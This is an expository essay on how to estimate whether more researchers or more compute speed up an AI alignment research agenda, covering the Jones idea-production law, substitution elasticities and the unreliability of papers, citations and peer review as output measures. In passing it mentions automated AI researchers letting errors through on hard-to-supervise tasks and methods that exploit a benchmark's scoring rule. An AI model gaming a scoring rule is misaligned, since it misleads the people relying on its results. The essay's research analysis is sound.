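# Measuring the returns to more researchers and more compute in an alignment research agenda

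## The dispute over what limits an alignment agenda

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems that may come to outperform the people in charge of them. The field is divided into research agendas, each a line of research with a shared problem and shared methods. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey, lists dozens of them. For most, it gives a "theory of change" (how success would make AI safer), the standing critiques, the recent outputs and a rough count of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work.

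Interpretability, one of the two main examples used here, is research that tries to explain what a model computes internally. Training, rather than a programmer, sets a language model's billions of numerical weights, so engineers can observe its outputs without knowing what produced them. Researchers hope that explaining how a model works internally would let them predict how it will act in untested situations and detect dangerous aims that its answers do not reveal.

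One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). When a model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely means anything to a person, because the model spreads many concepts across the same numbers. An SAE is a small network that represents the list using a few active units from a large dictionary, then approximately rebuilds the list from those units. Each unit is called a latent, and researchers hope each one will match something a person can name. The difference between the rebuilt list and the original is the reconstruction error. Larger dictionaries take more compute to train, so SAEs are a natural place to look for returns to compute.

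Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Much current training relies on someone judging whether an answer is good. If a model produces a proof or a large program that the judge cannot follow, the judge may reward whatever looks convincing. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small experimental version of this problem. Researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's error-prone labels, then measure how close the strong model gets to the score it would have reached with correct labels. If the weak model scores 60 per cent and the strong model would score 80 with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70 has recovered half the gap. Researchers can calculate this figure only because they have the correct labels, which nobody has in the situation the experiment imitates.

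People who work on alignment agendas disagree about whether progress is limited most by a shortage of researchers, compute, or good ideas. They are disagreeing about the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would raise progress most if the others stayed fixed. A funder who misidentifies it could pay for fifty engineers when one researcher with a better question would have helped more.

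### Do researchers stack?

In 2023 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, argued that alignment researchers do not "stack". He meant that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers does not let it finish in about a quarter of the time.

Soares's evidence was personal observation. Everyone he had seen arrive with the vision to lead had set off in a new direction. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known theorists, got no help from each other's programmes, and he thought the same of three later arrivals. He had also tried several ways to get research leaders to combine on one direction, and all had failed.

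In a toy model of the argument, every leader's path would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Adding a tenth or a hundredth leader would then not bring the first solution any sooner, because it would still arrive 30 years after the first leader began. Soares did not think the world was quite like this. Real paths differ in length, so newcomers help a little, and helpers and good operational support might speed up a leader on a given path by a factor of two or so. That last guess bears most directly on a single agenda because it implies that extra people can speed up the work only modestly, but it is not based on any measurement.

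Readers objected to the assumption that each path takes a fixed 30 years. One proposed that each path's length is random, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years. With *n* independent leaders, the expected wait for the first success is then 30/*n* years, so four leaders would take seven and a half years on average, the same as if their work had stacked perfectly. But under an exponential distribution, a leader who has worked for ten years without success is no closer to it than one who has just started, so the model fits a lottery better than research that depends on accumulated knowledge.

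Another reader looked at the quality of the best result instead of its date. If the value of research bets is heavy-tailed, so that a few are worth vastly more than the rest, the best of a large batch will probably be far better than the best of a small one. In this reader's simulation, the expected best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of bets, which requires a very heavy tail. If value follows a bell curve, going from 10 bets to 40 raises the expected best only from about 1.5 to about 2.2 standard deviations above the average.

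The same reader granted that Soares's point holds if every bet needs some minimum time before it can pay off. If each path takes ten years of groundwork and then a random wait that averages twenty more, one leader needs 30 years on average and four leaders on separate paths need 15, but no number of leaders can get below ten. Parallel bets can therefore be well worth making even though serial work sets a minimum time, and the disagreement is about how long that minimum is.

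Other replies questioned whether the subject itself keeps researchers' efforts from adding up. One commenter said that coordinating researchers is a separate skill, so a few failed attempts by people trained in mathematics are unsurprising. Another argued that even dead ends help, because later researchers start with a better understanding of the problem.

Soares's original observation also has a selection problem. Soares counted people with the drive to push somewhere new and set aside those doing "incremental work", and people picked for their originality will look as if they never join existing work. SAE researchers, by contrast, plainly respond to one another's work. The 44 outputs that Arb Research lists under sparse coding for 2025 include new SAE designs, a shared benchmark for comparing them, and papers that criticise the whole approach. It is harder to say whether the result is faster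 progress or only more papers.

### More directions than people

The opposite complaint comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, wrote that human researchers are the bottleneck: "We have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them." They argue that this shortage forces a trade-off, because working on well-specified problems takes researchers' time away from the vaguer, riskier work that most needs human judgment.

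They propose having AI agents do the well-specified part of the work. In principle, they write, thousands of agents in parallel could compress months of human research into hours. A laboratory could then buy compute instead of hiring researchers, at least for tasks that a program can score, which makes a shortage of researchers harder to distinguish from a shortage of compute.

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made a similar claim in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* about failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. They say human time still limits work on these failures because someone has to propose each method, run the experiment, and check that the fix holds in new settings without damaging the model's general ability. Both groups offer their claims as reasons to build automated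 researchers, but neither estimates what twice as many people would achieve.

Soares and the Anthropic researchers may both be right, because they address different questions. Soares asks how long it will take to solve alignment, while Wen and colleagues discuss how many promising directions have nobody working on them. A hundred new researchers could take up a hundred of those directions without making a solution arrive much sooner.

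### Ideas, and the institutions around them

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks most agendas are stuck instead at formalization, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. Formalization is one of Africa's four groups of research tasks. The others are carrying out specified experiments, such as training an SAE on a given layer; open-ended technical work, such as working out what one of the SAE's latents represents; and judging which directions deserve attention at all. AI is quickly taking over the specified experiments. By their own account, three of the five agendas that Africa's team follows lack the right crisp questions. Africa's advice is to stop funding implementation capacity and invest in people with good research taste.

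The best evidence in the essay comes from scalable oversight. In debate, one of the agenda's main methods, AI systems argue a question in front of a judge. According to Africa, Google DeepMind's work on debate has moved slowly despite a very strong team with access to automation. Jury members were too correlated with one another, and the team lacked benchmarks to improve against. More labor could not easily solve either problem, which is roughly what we would expect if the agenda were short of ideas, though this is a single case reported second-hand.

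The Anthropic work partly supports Africa's view. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations, which is largely formalization. Chen and colleagues found that giving their agents a human-written idea to start from did not improve results. This does not clearly count against Africa, because the agents worked on failures that people had already turned into benchmarks, which is the hard step Africa describes.

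Extra labour could do harm where nobody has taken that step. Chen and colleagues cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) for the argument that an automated researcher can be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks, because flawed human judgment lets its errors through. They count scalable oversight among those tasks. On this view, the marginal return, the extra progress from one more unit of an input, could be negative.

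*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that progress on automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that the main bottleneck is structural barriers rather than a scarce research input. It disputes the assumption that alignment research is short of capability and will therefore become more productive as the AI systems that create the risk improve. Some forecasters have built on that assumption and expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. If the paper is right, a laboratory could receive far better AI researchers and gain little from them.

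### What each diagnosis predicts

These diagnoses imply different predictions about what happens within one agenda when a single input changes, though they sound alike because everyone involved wants more alignment progress and thinks something is scarce. Hardly any of the people above spelled out their predictions, but most can be inferred from what each person thinks is missing.

| What is scarce | Researchers double | Compute doubles | A good new idea arrives |
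|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (Wen and colleagues) | Progress rises nearly in proportion | Little change, unless AI agents can do the work | Little change; the idea joins a queue |
| Compute | Little change; more people share the same machines | Progress rises sharply | Little change, unless the idea makes experiments cheaper |
| Ideas (Africa) | Little change if the newcomers run experiments, a large one if they can frame questions | More experiments on badly posed questions | Progress jumps, and people and compute become more useful |
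| Serial time (Soares) | A modest speed-up, with a ceiling of about two | Little change | A new path opens, with a long wait of its own |
| Institutional capacity (*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*) | Little change until organisations can use them | Little change, for the same reason | Slow uptake |

Real agendas are harder to classify than the table suggests. Researchers produce ideas, so hiring may speed up an agenda that is short of ideas, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it had been short of people to run experiments. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the new hires can judge which experiments are worth running or can only run experiments that others have specified. A large grant also usually pays for new hires and more compute in the same year, so the growth that follows fits several rows of the table.

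### Why the unit is one agenda

These predictions all concern a single agenda. They lose most of their meaning when applied to the whole field, because a field can grow by adding agendas without speeding up the existing ones.

The field's output can grow because researchers open new agendas, as happened with emergent misalignment. This is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Arb Research describes it as "a new agenda which quickly led to a stream of exciting work", and credits it with 17 outputs and between 10 and 50 FTEs. In the same review, sparse coding, the heading for SAE work, had 44 outputs and 50 to 100 FTEs. The 17 outputs on emergent misalignment raise the field's total, but they are no evidence that another SAE researcher would have achieved anything. In Soares's picture, if every new leader opens a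 new path, the field's output rises with each arrival, even if no path takes less time.

Adding together the progress of different agendas also assumes that they advance the same goal. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Švarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three concepts of alignment, each tied to its own research programmes, and argue that a realistic intervention can advance one while working against another. If they are right, some of the progress counted in a field-wide total is a setback by another researcher's definition of alignment.

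Using the agenda as the unit leaves open where one agenda ends. Arb Research files sparse coding separately from "reverse engineering", which had 100 to 200 FTEs, though both belong to interpretability. It also lists one OpenAI paper on emergent misalignment under three different agendas. Arb spent about two hours on each entry and says it is not a specialist in almost any of it, so the headcounts are rough as well. The boundary matters more than the rough counts. If the agenda covers only SAEs, a researcher who moves to a neighbouring method counts as a loss, but if it covers all of interpretability, the same move is not counted, and a fashionable new method can look like higher productivity in the old ones. Anyone estimating returns has to fix the boundary before counting people or results, because choosing it afterwards can produce almost any answer.

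## How returns to research are defined and estimated

Testing any of these predictions takes a formula that links research input to progress. Most estimates start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth across a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. They call it the Jones law of motion:

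(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the level of output that research has reached. For a chess program, A could be its efficiency, meaning how little computing it needs to play at a given strength. dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising, so the left side is a growth rate, such as 10 per cent a year. I is the research input, for instance the number of researchers. The constant θ sets the overall pace and makes the units match. The remaining two terms, λ and β, are exponents.

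The input elasticity, λ, measures how strongly the current rate of progress responds to more input. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, an effect they call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. At that value, one extra person speeds up a team of ten by about 5 per cent and a team of a hundred by about 0.5 per cent.

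The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as A grows. With β = 0.5, a team that has quadrupled A improves it at half the earlier percentage rate. If λ = 0.5, restoring the earlier rate would take four times as many researchers. Output and input both quadruple in this example, so the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, equal 1. If r were 2, each doubling of input would eventually quadruple output.

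A funder who wants to know what ten more researchers would add next year needs an estimate of λ, while r matters for how far an agenda could get over decades of growing budgets. It is easy to quote one where the other is needed, and most published estimates are of r.

Under the law, extra input multiplies the speed of research. With λ = 0.5, twice the researchers would reach in about seven years what the original team would have reached in ten. A hundred times as many would need one year, and ten thousand times as many about five weeks. Ho and Whitfill (2025) object in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that no number of brilliant researchers could finish the work in minutes, since experiments take time to run and some discoveries have to come in sequence. The formula does not include the minimum time that Soares thought alignment research needs.

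### Four ways to estimate the returns

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. In steady growth the left side of the law is constant, so the fall in A^(−β) must exactly offset the rise in I^λ. This means β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I, so the ratio of the two growth rates is λ/β, which is r. The method needs only two numbers, but its estimate can be badly wrong when growth is not steady.

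With many observations, a researcher can run a regression. Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight-line relationship:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β log A + λ log I

The regression then gives λ and β separately. It works only if A rises in every period, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. A does not always rise; US productivity, for example, fell between 1976 and 1983. It is also hard to separate λ from β when A and I rise together, as they usually do. In the US data that Erdil and colleagues examined, the correlation between A and I was 0.974, so 67 years of data gave about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations.

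Maximum likelihood adds a random element to the law and finds the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. It can allow for sudden jumps, like the one in 2020 when the developers of the chess program Stockfish added a neural network. Erdil and colleagues consider it the best method when data are plentiful and the assumed pattern of randomness is about right.

Bayesian estimation suits fields with very little data. The researcher starts with a wide range of plausible values, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it. Erdil and colleagues began with a 90 per cent range for r of 0.027 to 37.5, and a single average growth rate narrowed it considerably. But the estimate depends partly on the prior, and one observation is not enough to test whether the law holds.

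The paper's best data came from Stockfish, with 255 measurements of the chess engine's efficiency. Research input was measured by the number of tests completed each day on its developers' testing platform. Maximum likelihood gave λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. By this estimate, doubling the amount of testing would raise the current rate of progress by 31 per cent. The growth-ratio method does much worse here. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which puts r at 2.4, nearly three times the maximum likelihood estimate.

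For four other kinds of software they had only an average rate of improvement, so they used the Bayesian method. They measured research input by the number of people publishing on each subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r (median) | 90% interval | Growth-ratio estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
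| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (optimising under linear constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

These intervals are too wide to guide a budget. For linear programming, doubling the input would eventually raise efficiency by a fifth at the bottom of the range and more than eightfold at the top.

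### When the input measure explains nothing

Erdil and colleagues propose that a measure of research input should, at minimum, make the law fit the data better than it does without the measure. The baseline for this test sets λ to 0, which removes the input I from the equation, so progress follows the same course however many people work on it. Erdil and colleagues report that in practice, possibly no available input measure significantly beats this baseline.

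The US productivity data come from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. The best-fitting λ for these data was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and a test against λ = 0 gave a p-value of 0.13, too high to reject λ = 0. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data are only weak evidence that this measure of research had any influence on productivity. For the chess data, the same test gave a p-value of 0.004, low enough to reject λ = 0, but allowing λ to vary improved predictions for the last fifth of the series only slightly.

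A test can fail even when researchers are achieving something. The analyst may have counted the wrong people or measured output badly, or the input and output may have risen too smoothly together to separate. Bloom's team abandoned several case studies because they could not find an input that matched the output. For example, the price of light fell because of better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and the team did not know how to count all the research behind these advances. If an alignment agenda's headcount and benchmark scores both rise, that is therefore very weak evidence that the extra people caused the improvement.

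### Adding compute

So far I has been a single quantity, but the dispute is about researchers and compute separately. Economists usually combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity function:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. F is the effective research effort that compute and researchers produce together, and it replaces I in the Jones law. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can substitute for the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

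Suppose an agenda starts with one unit of each input and equal weights, then hires until it has ten times as many researchers. Its effort rises 4.3 times if σ is 2, because (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² is 4.33. At σ = 0.5 it rises only 1.8 times, since 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) is 1.82, and as σ approaches 0 it does not rise at all. The next purchase matters too:

| σ | Effort after hiring tenfold | Extra effort from doubling researchers again | Extra effort from doubling compute instead |
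|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 73% | 21% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 5% | 83% |
| Near 0 | No change | None | 100% |

With the same staff and machines, the same agenda is short of researchers at σ = 2 and short of compute at σ = 0.5, so the binding constraint cannot be identified from the number of people and chips alone. The rate of progress is proportional to effort raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, a 4.3-fold rise in effort roughly doubles the current rate.

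When σ is below 1, hiring alone can increase effort only up to a limit, and that limit is very sensitive to σ. In the example above, an unlimited supply of researchers would only double effort at σ = 0.5. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour speeds up software progress about 30-fold. Economists would call the inputs complements in both cases, so that term alone is a poor guide to how much hiring could achieve.

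### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover 2014 to 2024.

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and research compute that gets the job done. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, such a company uses more compute per employee, and the shift is larger if compute is a good replacement for people. They therefore regressed the log of compute per employee on the log of the ratio of wages to compute prices, with a separate baseline for each company. The slope, σ, was 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

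Whitfill and Wu's other model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the scale of the leading models, so each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. They counted these experiments by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow a negative σ, so the sensible reading is that σ is about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

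The contradiction comes from how the price of compute is measured. Over the decade, the companies spent a shrinking share of their money on staff and a growing share on compute. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, so the companies were probably replacing staff with compute. But the cost of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. If the companies spent a larger share on compute even as it became more expensive by this measure, they probably could not replace it with staff.

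Neither estimate is based on good data. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. For most companies and years, wages come from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Worst of all, Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that fraction to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments, so all the variation in experiments per employee comes from headcount. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

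The first estimate is also less secure because it depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different calculation lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. The paper describes the results of its checks as qualitatively similar, but this change matters because a σ below 1 would limit how far hiring could raise research output without more compute.

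Which model of research returns suits an alignment agenda depends on whether findings from small AI models carry over to large ones. If they do, an interpretability researcher can experiment on small models and needs little extra compute as the leading models grow. If researchers have to study each new model directly, they need more compute with every generation. Whether findings carry over may well vary by agenda.

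### Estimates from 2026

Newer work has not settled the value of σ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) takes a value of 0.61 from an existing model of AI automation and varies it from 0 to 0.83.

There are more estimates of r, and many are near 1. Cunningham and colleagues use the growth-ratio method, weighting each input's growth by its share of spending. Algorithms were improving about threefold a year, and staff and experimental compute were each growing about threefold, so r is roughly 1. But they also list a newer estimate of tenfold algorithmic improvement a year, which would raise r to 2.1 in the same calculation. Input growth is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share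 of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and the calculation leaves this out.

Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) by dividing growth in the efficiency of running AI models by growth in laboratory staff. The same paper lists earlier estimates, including Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, which used published papers as the input. Ho and Whitfill also used OpenAI's staff and compute since ChatGPT's release as the input. Their growth rates for these imply an r of about 0.96, about half their estimate from published papers.

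These figures describe what happens when all inputs grow together, so they overstate the return to hiring alone. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If σ is 1, adding researchers while compute stays fixed gives only the remaining third of the return. A third of their 0.96 estimate is about 0.32, so doubling the staff would eventually raise output by about a quarter. An agenda that spends nearly all its money on salaries would lose much less of the return by holding compute fixed. Every estimate here concerns how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of capability, and none was made for an alignment agenda.

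### When only the best attempt counts

In the Jones law, every bit of effort increases A a little. Some research is more like a search, where ten teams try ten methods and everyone then uses the best one. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) analyses this case, building on a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum. Each attempt's value is drawn at random from a distribution, and only the highest value so far matters. After many attempts, the chance that the next one sets a record is about one divided by the number already made.

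Suppose the values of research attempts follow an exponential distribution, in which very good results quickly become rare. The expected best of n attempts is then the average value times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). That is 2.93 times the average for 10 attempts and 4.28 times for 40, so quadrupling the attempts raises the expected best by about 46 per cent. The fortieth attempt adds only a fortieth of the average value. Doubling the average value would double the expected best, so under these assumptions, ideas twice as valuable on average would help the agenda more than quadrupling the number of researchers.

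Extra attempts are worth more if the value of results has a Pareto tail, because extreme successes are then much less rare than under a thinner-tailed distribution. With an exponent of 2, results twice as good are only four times as rare. The expected value of the best result then grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so going from 10 attempts to 40 about doubles it. Under either distribution, the agenda may publish four times as many papers, so a count of papers is a poor guide to how far the best method has advanced.

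The Pareto case is a version of the Jones law. If the tail has exponent β, the best of n attempts grows like n^(1/β). When each researcher makes one attempt a year, then apart from chance the best result grows at the rate (1/β) A^(−β) I, which is the Jones law with λ equal to 1. In the exponential case, r is not constant. Each doubling of attempts adds the same amount to a higher record, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking. An estimate of r from an agenda's early years would in this case be too high for later years.

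Jones adds that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Ten techniques that researchers can include or leave out give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. If researchers could evaluate all of them, doubling the number of techniques would nearly double the expected value of the best combination, even if values follow an exponential distribution. In practice they can test only a small fraction, so extra researchers or AI agents would have many left to test. All this assumes that attempts are independent, so forty people trying small variations on one method count as far fewer than forty attempts.

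### Where a single agenda breaks the assumptions

The chess estimate drew on hundreds of measurements, a log of the testing that went into the program, and a measure of output that everyone accepted, none of which an alignment agenda has. The Jones law has three unknown parameters, so fitting it requires the level of A on at least four dates, and more if the data are noisy. With yearly measurements, collecting four data points would take at least three years, and the agenda's methods may have changed by then. A Bayesian estimate is still possible with less data, but the result would depend mostly on the prior assumptions.

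Progress also affects how many researchers work on an agenda. If an impressive result draws people in and further results follow, a regression may attribute to the newcomers advances that would have happened without them. If funders instead send people to agendas that are stuck, the regression will understate what those people contribute. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects progress only by changing the number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for chess and did not find a satisfactory one.

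Random assignment would avoid the problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomised amounts of labour and compute, and note that using AI labour in place of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Their opinions would be weaker evidence than experiments, but the first two questions hold one input fixed while changing the other.

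Estimates of r also depend on whether outside contributors are counted. Ho and Whitfill note that language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research, though a count of language researchers would leave out their inventors. Interpretability similarly benefits from coding agents and openly released models that other people built. If an agenda's output quadruples while its own headcount rises eightfold, the growth-ratio method gives an r of 0.67. If the wider group whose work contributed only doubled in size, counting that group instead gives an r of 2. Fixing the agenda's boundary in advance does not determine which group to count.

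A is the hardest quantity to measure. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues could convert playing strength into efficiency, counting roughly every 99 rating points as a doubling. If they had used the rating directly, a rise from 3,000 to 3,100 would have counted as 3 per cent growth. Alignment researchers have no agreed conversion. Suppose a scalable oversight team doubles in size, and the share of the weak-to-strong gap that its methods recover rises from 60 to 80 per cent. One analyst might measure output by the recovered share, which grew by a third, and get an r of about 0.4. Another might count the halving of the unrecovered share as a doubling of output and get an r of 1. They could disagree this much even if both accepted that the benchmark measures the right thing.

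## Measuring output when experts disagree about its quality

Alignment researchers often disagree about something more basic than how to scale a benchmark score: which results count as progress.

Take an invented example. An interpretability agenda grows from 10 researchers to 40, and its output grows from 20 papers a year to 100. One camp counts every paper. The other thinks that only papers on one central problem matter, perhaps detecting hidden aims, and by its count output rose from 4 papers a year to 5. If papers per year stand in for the rate of progress, λ is the logarithm of the growth in output divided by the logarithm of the growth in staff:

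All papers: ln(100/20) / ln(40/10) = 1.16

Central papers: ln(5/4) / ln(40/10) = 0.16

The first camp can argue that the agenda should keep hiring, because papers per researcher rose from 2 to 2.5. The second can reply that central papers per researcher fell from 0.4 to 0.125, so the agenda must be short of something other than people. Both calculations are correct, but the camps disagree about which papers to count. A longer record would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't settle that disagreement.

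The second camp has less data. If paper counts vary by chance as independent events do, the 95 per cent interval around its elasticity estimate of 0.16 runs from about −0.8 to 1.1, so central output might have grown in proportion to staff. The camp should also count only the researchers who worked on the central problem, since it counts only the papers on that problem. If 8 of the original 10 researchers and 12 of the later 40 did, the elasticity is 0.55.

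People can disagree widely about which research counts as work on aligning superintelligent AI. *PSA*, a forum post arguing that almost nobody does this work directly, names three groups that do, plus some scattered individuals. One commenter put the number at "a few hundred people" because they included research on supervising and understanding current models. Another asked why a speculative form of interpretability should count when work building on today's methods did not.

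### Five measures of output

| Measure | What it captures | How it can rise without progress |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Finished work that someone chose to publish | Researchers split results into smaller papers, or write them faster |
| Citations | How much other researchers use or discuss a result | A growing field has more papers to do the citing |
| Expert ratings | Importance and rigour, which counts miss | Raters favour work like their own, or relax their standards |
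| Benchmark scores | Performance on a fixed task | Newer models score higher anyway, or a method exploits the scoring rule |
| Use in deployed systems | A developer found the method worth its cost | Developers adopt what is cheap, popular with customers or good publicity |

The number of papers a leading conference accepts can rise even if the papers are no better, because a conference that accepts a steady share of papers will accept more whenever researchers submit more. The International Conference on Learning Representations, for example, accepted about 32 per cent of reviewed papers in both 2024 and 2025 (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026, *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*).

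Papers that experts rate highly can differ from those that are cited most. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compared reviewers' scores with citations for papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014, a large machine learning conference that they had chaired. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations seven years later was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Scores did predict citations among rejected papers, so the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. The accepted papers' narrow range of scores may explain part of the difference. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality because they don't count uses in industry and public policy.

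Deployment is better evidence that a method works outside the laboratory, because the developer suffers some of the consequences if it fails. But methods meant for future systems cannot be deployed yet, and companies do not publish everything they use. A commenter on *PSA* guessed that the post also reflected a worry that people trying to align current systems will drift towards methods that work only because the models are weak. If they do, deployment could increase without progress on the problem that the second camp cares about.

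### Random error and systematic bias

Random error scatters ratings around the true value, which can hide a real change in quality. Averaging over many papers reduces this error. In the invented agenda, suppose one reviewer rates each of the 20 earlier and 100 later papers. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of only about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual ratings, even if those ratings are nearly useless for ranking any two papers.

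Random error in a small sample can also produce a spurious pattern. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents. One score measured how often a model correctly cleared harmless records of agent behaviour, and another measured how little of a harmful task it would complete. The two scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

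Systematic bias pushes measurements in one direction, and collecting more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. It distorts estimates of returns most when it grows with the input. Suppose an agenda quadruples its staff but its real rate of progress stays the same. If the larger community produces four times as many citations, an analyst who measures output by citations will estimate λ at 1 when the true value is 0. If reviewers instead become harsher as more researchers join the agenda, a real improvement can look like a decline.

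The Jones law complicates this distinction because A appears on both sides of the equation. If A is measured too high one year, growth over the following year looks slow. That resembles progress getting harder, so a regression can overestimate β even when the error is random.

### How far reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26 per cent). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 882 papers from the 2021 conference. The committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them, compared with the 35 per cent expected from random decisions. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In a related survey, even co-authors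 disagreed roughly a third of the time about the relative merits of their joint papers.

The committees agreed least on which papers to highlight. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This disagreement matters if a few results are worth far more than the rest, because averaging over many papers does not identify them.

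Evidence about whether reviewing has got worse since then is mixed. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two first-round ratings of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027, while the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. In their simulations, new reviewers would accept 56 per cent of the papers accepted in 2023 and 47 per cent of those accepted in 2027. Fewer papers stood out as clearly good, so ordinary differences of opinion decided more cases, but reviewers did not become more erratic, at least up to 2025. Most of the drop in the final year came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

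*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) covers the same conference from 2017 to 2025, estimates that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, and finds no robust trend. The two studies are compatible, because Huang used scores from after reviewers had discussed the papers, and Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in post-discussion scores. But discussion can make reviewers agree more without making their judgements more accurate. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

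Cortes and Lawrence also point out that two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. *APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, reports that committees of language models can be much more consistent than human committees, but this consistency does not show that they pick better research.

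The largest recent study of expert ratings, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. Scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on puzzles from their own papers, and the study analysed 25,139 sets of ratings. Scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those hypotheses as less novel. Mentors may also prefer work that resembles their own when they rate the fellows they supervise. AI judges were a poor substitute for the scientists because their ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the experts' on any criterion, and they rarely gave a weak idea a low score.

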